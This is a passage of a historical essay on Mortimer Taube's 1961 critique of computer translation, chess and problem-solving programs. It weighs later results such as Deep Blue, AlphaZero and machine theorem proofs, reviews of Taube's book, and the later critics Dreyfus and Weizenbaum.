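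Suppose a project costs $1 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. With one chance in twenty of success, its expected return is $5 million, so it is worth trying. With one chance in a thousand, the expected return is $100,000, and it isn't. Success is possible in both cases, so the decision depends on how likely it is, and an early result such as Samuel's is evidence about that. Taube's principle therefore counts against funding research merely because success is possible, but not against trying something that may well fail, since a researcher who tries to build a translating machine has not yet accepted any explanation.

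Some researchers did promise more than they had evidence for. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied angrily in the journal that had published the prediction. According to Skinner, Bellman complained that forecasters have little to lose, because one prediction that comes true "completely overshadows the one hundred wild ones". Simon later said he had expected many more people to work on computer chess.

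Critics can also ask too much of a new machine. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation called this the "argument of invidious comparison" in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, with an analogy to aeroplanes. An aeroplane can fly even though it cannot perch on a branch, and the Wright brothers' first flight was still a flight even though it lasted twelve seconds. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky (1982) similarly warned against being intimidated by "our Beethovens and Einsteins", because we understand so little about ordinary thinking.

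Armer's reply works well against someone who dismisses a checkers program because it loses to champions. Taube's objection in his letter was different, because he thought that even a champion program would not be playing. The aeroplane is still a useful comparison, since people extended the word "fly" from birds to aeroplanes without supposing that aeroplanes flap their wings, and they have extended "play" to computers in much the same way.

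### What later machines refute

Years later, an online list of scientists' mistaken pessimism included Taube's line about football, because computers had soon started beating amateur and then expert chess players. A reader objected that Taube never denied that machines could choose good moves. In context, he was saying that choosing moves without a player's experience of the board is not playing. The list's author then marked the example as probably wrong.

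The objection is right about the letter, and no chess result can refute a claim about experience. But read this way, the letter does not answer Wiener. Wiener feared that a machine trained on a war game would ruin the country, and that harm would be the same whether or not the machine had really been playing.

Taube's claim in the book that learning to play cannot be mechanized is easier to test. Wiener's friends had guessed that machines would play chess at master level in 10 to 25 years, and a program called Belle did so in 1983, after 23 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2001 Jonathan Schaeffer could list world-class programs for backgammon, checkers, chess, Othello and Scrabble. Several relied heavily on knowledge people had put in, so a defender of Taube could say the programmers had done much of the learning.

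That defence does not work for AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and random play. It had no human games to study and no list of useful features like the one Samuel gave his program. After less than a day of playing against itself, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, in a 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws. It had gone from knowing the rules to playing well, which Taube said no machine could do.

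Newell and Simon's forecast about theorems also came true much later than they expected. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about Boolean algebra that had been open for some sixty years. A far more famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Neither proof is evidence that people solve problems the way GPS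 did, so neither answers Taube's objection to GPS as a theory of human thought.

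## Taube's criticism of science, the reviews, and the later critics

### Critics for science

Taube saw mechanical translation and the General Problem Solver as symptoms of a wider fault in science. At the front of his book, in a passage that Bardi quotes, he described science as "an activity carried out by men, not by demigods". Literature, the arts and religion all have critics, and he thought science needed them too. He wrote that people dismiss literary critics as sour and critics of religion as heretics, and that critics of science could expect to be "pilloried and what is worse, disregarded".

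Taube wanted critics of science to judge a whole field without working in it, as literary critics judge novels without writing them. Science already has referees, and laboratories that repeat each other's experiments, but the referee of a paper on alchemy would have been an alchemist, who might catch a careless distillation but would never ask whether anyone should be looking for the philosopher's stone. An outside critic, however, knows less about the field. Bar-Hillel had worked on mechanical translation for years before he turned against its main aim, and he could write sentences that his colleagues' programs would get wrong. Taube's argument, by Jahoda's account, relied on a one-to-one match between languages that IBM's machine had already worked without.

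### The addendum on aberrations

Taube made his general case in the addendum. He began with alchemy and phrenology, which every scientist would now call aberrations, then turned to astrology and numerology, which everyone places on the fringe. He then asked, "is the line between cloth and fringe so sharp?" His next examples were telepathy, general semantics (a movement to cure muddled thinking by reforming the use of words), psychoanalysis, progressive education, opinion polling and the science of hotel keeping. He concluded that "neither public acceptance nor academic respectability is any guarantee" that an enterprise is sound.

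The conclusion is correct, since phrenology had societies and journals and was still wrong. But physics is respectable too, so the argument doesn't settle whether any particular field is sound. It removes one defence of research on thinking machines, that serious institutions paid for it, but adds no evidence against the research. The list is less fair than the argument. Opinion polls, for instance, face a public test at every election. After American polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman in 1948, the pollsters changed how they chose their samples.

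Taube also complained that "science" had become "an accolade, a laurel with which an enterprise is crowned", rather than the name of an activity. He thought there was bad science just as there is bad poetry, and that thousands of people were in science the way others are in advertising or retailing. His point is useful in thinking about funding, because if "scientific" already means "good", an official who approves a project for being scientific does so without evaluating it.

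Taube held his own field to the same standard. In 1965 he published a note, summarized by Vieira and Karpinski, on what he called the "pseudo-mathematics" of relevance. Researchers had begun to rate retrieval systems by percentages of relevant documents, notably in the Cranfield Project, a series of tests that began in 1957. To take an invented example, suppose a system returns ten reports, and one engineer considers eight relevant while another considers only five. The system scores 80 per cent or 50 per cent, and there is no way to calculate which score is right. Taube doubted that anyone could measure relevance accurately across different systems. He was not neutral, since his Uniterm system was one of those in the Cranfield tests.

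### Telling an aberration from a young science

A young science may also have standing without results, so Taube's definition of an aberration needs a further test. Bardi connects him with Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle prove it false, and says that Taube thought the theories of AI largely untestable. Yet the field's most notorious claims were easy to test. Simon had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the three years had passed. Popper's test doesn't help much here because phrenology passes it too, since anyone could compare the bumps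 on people's heads with their characters.

What researchers do after a prediction fails is more revealing. Dreyfus traced what happened to the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1958 they described it as good in the opening but not yet fully debugged, and Simon repeated his forecasts based on it. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat it in 35 moves. According to Dreyfus, the three researchers kept quiet about their disappointments, and Simon next wrote about a program for "highly creative" endgames, which considered only attacks made up of continual checks. But Newell admitted in a December 1962 technical report that most of the problems of organizing such programs, including GPS, were still partly or wholly unsolved. By this standard the researchers behaved badly in public but rather better in their technical reports.

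The test also takes time, and Taube was judging work that was mostly less than ten years old. He should also have separated a field's aim from its method. Dreyfus remarked that people did eventually make gold from lead, centuries after the alchemists, once they had given up alchemy and reached the level of the atomic nucleus. Mechanical translation has a similar history, since hand-written rules gave way to systems trained on examples. "Aberration" is a defensible word for some of the methods of 1961, but Taube applied it to the aims as well.

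### Defence systems and public money

The chapters on people and machines have had less influence than the rest of the book. Jahoda listed "man-machine relations" among the book's weighty subjects but did not mention them again. Still, Taube's main thesis has a clear consequence for defence. A computer can follow a blip on a radar screen and calculate where a fighter should meet it because both tasks are formal, but deciding what the blip means may not be a formal task.

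An incident in October 1960 illustrates the problem, though it is not known to appear in the book. The new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. Officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The computer had no information about where Khrushchev was or why it mattered, just as the translation programs had none about the sizes of toy boxes. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of such a system, but it is weaker support for the claim that no machine could ever weigh this kind of evidence.

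Bardi writes that Taube was deeply concerned about public money and feared that inflated promises would divert it from more pressing needs. None of the passages he quotes from Taube mentions money, so it is hard to tell how much of this concern is Bardi's elaboration. Dreyfus did report, using figures from an article in *Science*, that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on mechanical translation research in ten years.

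Taube also depended on government money. His firm had developed Uniterm in a six-month study with the Armed Services Technical Information Agency, and its later clients included the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force. It took some courage to criticize other work his customers funded, though a cynic could point out that his firm was competing for the same budgets.

### The reviews

Jahoda, of Esso Research and Engineering, reviewed the book in September 1962. He found it interesting and often amusing, but its tone made him doubt Taube's detachment, which he called "an essential characteristic of a critic". He thought Taube's own line about the fox and the hound showed that Taube sensed the problem. He thought librarians could read the book simply as reassurance that computers would not take their jobs, though it also questioned the work of leading researchers. He recalled that Taube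 had made serious charges against traditional indexes about ten years earlier, when introducing Uniterm. Librarians were still debating those charges, and Jahoda thought the debate had done the profession good. He had no doubt that the new book would stimulate work in the same way.

Taube's tone is poor evidence about his arguments, which Jahoda reported without testing. One of the book's two reviewers in American Documentation in 1962 was C. D. Gull, who had co-written Taube's 1952 paper on coordinate indexing while working for Taube's firm.

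Two more reviews appeared that year in journals that researchers on thinking machines were more likely to read, Laing's in *Behavioral Science* and Reitman's in *Science*. Paul Armer mentioned both in a footnote to his essay in *Computers and Thought* (1963), an anthology of the main early papers on AI, and advised readers of Taube's book to look them up. People entering the field could thus learn of the book and its reviews from the same footnote.

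Taube's most eminent supporter was Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Bardi, following Garvey, reports that Weinberg agreed that science should face the same criticism as the arts and hoped the book would have influence beyond AI. Weinberg thus supported Taube's case for critics of science, without necessarily agreeing that machines can't translate.

The general public was hearing a similar message. In October 1961 Science News ran a feature titled *Electronic Computers Are Not "Think" Machines*. McGraw-Hill published Taube's book as a paperback, and a library catalogue lists a third printing from 1971, the year before Dreyfus's book came out.

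### Hubert Dreyfus

Dreyfus based his 1965 paper on an informal talk he had given the previous year at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. In it he complained that philosophers were out of touch with what computers were doing and were debating whether robots could love or be conscious. He thought the reasonable question was how far anyone could program a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognize patterns. Taube, another philosopher, had written about the first three of these tasks in 1961.

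Dreyfus may not have known that. Taube is missing from the paper's 43-item bibliography and from the index of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus did cite Armer's essay, which has a footnote about Taube, but he may not have followed up the footnote.

Dreyfus made a narrower claim than Taube about what machines cannot do. He argued that digital computers lack three abilities that people use all the time. The first is "fringe consciousness", such as a chess player's vague awareness of the whole board, which draws attention to a promising area before the player works through any moves. The second is telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. The third is tolerating ambiguity, as when people take a sentence in the sense that fits the situation without first listing every sense it could have. Dreyfus expected computers to make progress in simple formal systems,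 where these abilities aren't needed. He thought progress elsewhere would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

Dreyfus, with his idea of fringe consciousness, and Taube, with his "penumbra" of unspoken alternatives, both thought that people understand things against a background they do not directly attend to. Taube based this on a theory of meaning borrowed from Whitehead. Dreyfus relied more on descriptions of how people perceive and solve problems, and on the record of the programs themselves, which makes his case easier to check.

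In the 1972 book Dreyfus also distinguished the claim that people do not follow rules when they act intelligently from the claim that no set of rules could describe what they do. The first can be true while the second is false. A cyclist keeps her balance without applying an equation, but a physicist can write an equation for how the cyclist balances, and an engineer might use it to build a bicycle that balances itself. Taube's objection to GPS as a theory of human thought depends only on the first claim, but his argument against mechanical translation depends on the second.

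Dreyfus was also better at the kind of criticism Taube had called for. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof shows that the two angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Dreyfus found the proof attributed to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

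Dreyfus attacked the leading researchers by name, and one of them answered at length. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, called his discussion "irresponsible" and his facts "almost always wrong", and complained that he had declared some programs impossible that a beginner could write. Taube had predicted that critics of science would be pilloried in this way. Readers outside the field could be kinder. Crossman, in *The Kiss and the Promise*, a review in a psychology journal, thought Dreyfus's 1972 book worth recommending for its introduction to AI alone. In a new edition twenty years later, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described the book as "a view of a bygone period of history", because he thought the rule-based research he had criticized had by then failed.

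### Joseph Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks back into questions. His later book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), is mainly about what computers should not do. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of the book, says he also wanted to show that there are kinds of research nobody should do.

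John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought Weizenbaum was arguing that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he had written the opposite. He saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He did think a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some matters, since a computer cannot grow up among people as a person does. He also thought it wrong to argue that something is impossible for computers purely because nobody yet knows how to do it. Jahoda reports that Taube inferred the impossibility of translating machines from failed attempts at formalization, which is an argument of this kind.

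Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and he did not see how that would be a cure in any full sense.

A machine that worked would undermine Taube's objection but not Weizenbaum's. If Taube was right, nobody needs to forbid machine psychotherapy, because a machine that cannot understand its patients will presumably fail to help them. If patients do get better, his argument loses its force, but Weizenbaum can still ask how the treatment has affected their view of themselves. The same difference applies to weapons. Taube's thesis implies that an officer should doubt that a fully automatic defence system would work, whereas Weizenbaum worried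 about systems that would work. He wrote that the chief sponsor of a project on speech recognition regarded it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield", and he expected governments to use the results for eavesdropping.

Weizenbaum also had a broader target than Taube. He mainly opposed the belief that any single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from science, religion or politics, though he also called the Department of Defense "on the whole bad" and thought that some AI researchers behaved irresponsibly when they spoke to the public. Taube wanted scientists to do better science, while Weizenbaum wanted people to recognize that much of what they reliably know, such as who their children are, doesn't come from science. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum named Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul as critics whose ideas deserve a hearing, but not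 Taube. There is no good evidence that Taube influenced either Weizenbaum or Dreyfus.

### Taube's rediscovery

Garvey argues that Taube's position as an insider sets him apart from most critics of AI in the past half-century, and that researchers and critics can both learn from him. But Taube was an insider only in machine searching, not in translation or chess. Weizenbaum, who wrote one of the best-known early programs, was closer to the research he criticized.

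Vieira and Karpinski, writing as historians of information science, analysed 52 documents by Taube or his firm and attributed five theses to him, most of them about librarianship and documentation. One is that science is fallible and open to criticism, but should not lose its standing because of that. This helps correct the impression left by his jokes about hotel keeping. They add that he favoured mechanization but did not believe in the "deification" of the artificial, and they see a parallel with current discussions of AI.

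Bardi extends the parallels much further, to facial recognition, quantum computing and gene editing. He writes that present debates about privacy and algorithmic bias reflect the concerns Taube raised. The passages he quotes do not support this, because they are about claims that go beyond the evidence. People who fear mass surveillance by facial recognition usually fear that the technology works, which is closer to Weizenbaum's worry about eavesdropping.

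Bardi's comparison of Taube with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend is also strained. Feyerabend denied that there is one correct scientific method, whereas Taube wanted scientists to follow a rule of method, which was never to accept an explanation merely because it could be true. Bardi likens the waste feared by Taube, whose clients included NASA, to the enthusiasm for space exploration during the Cold War.
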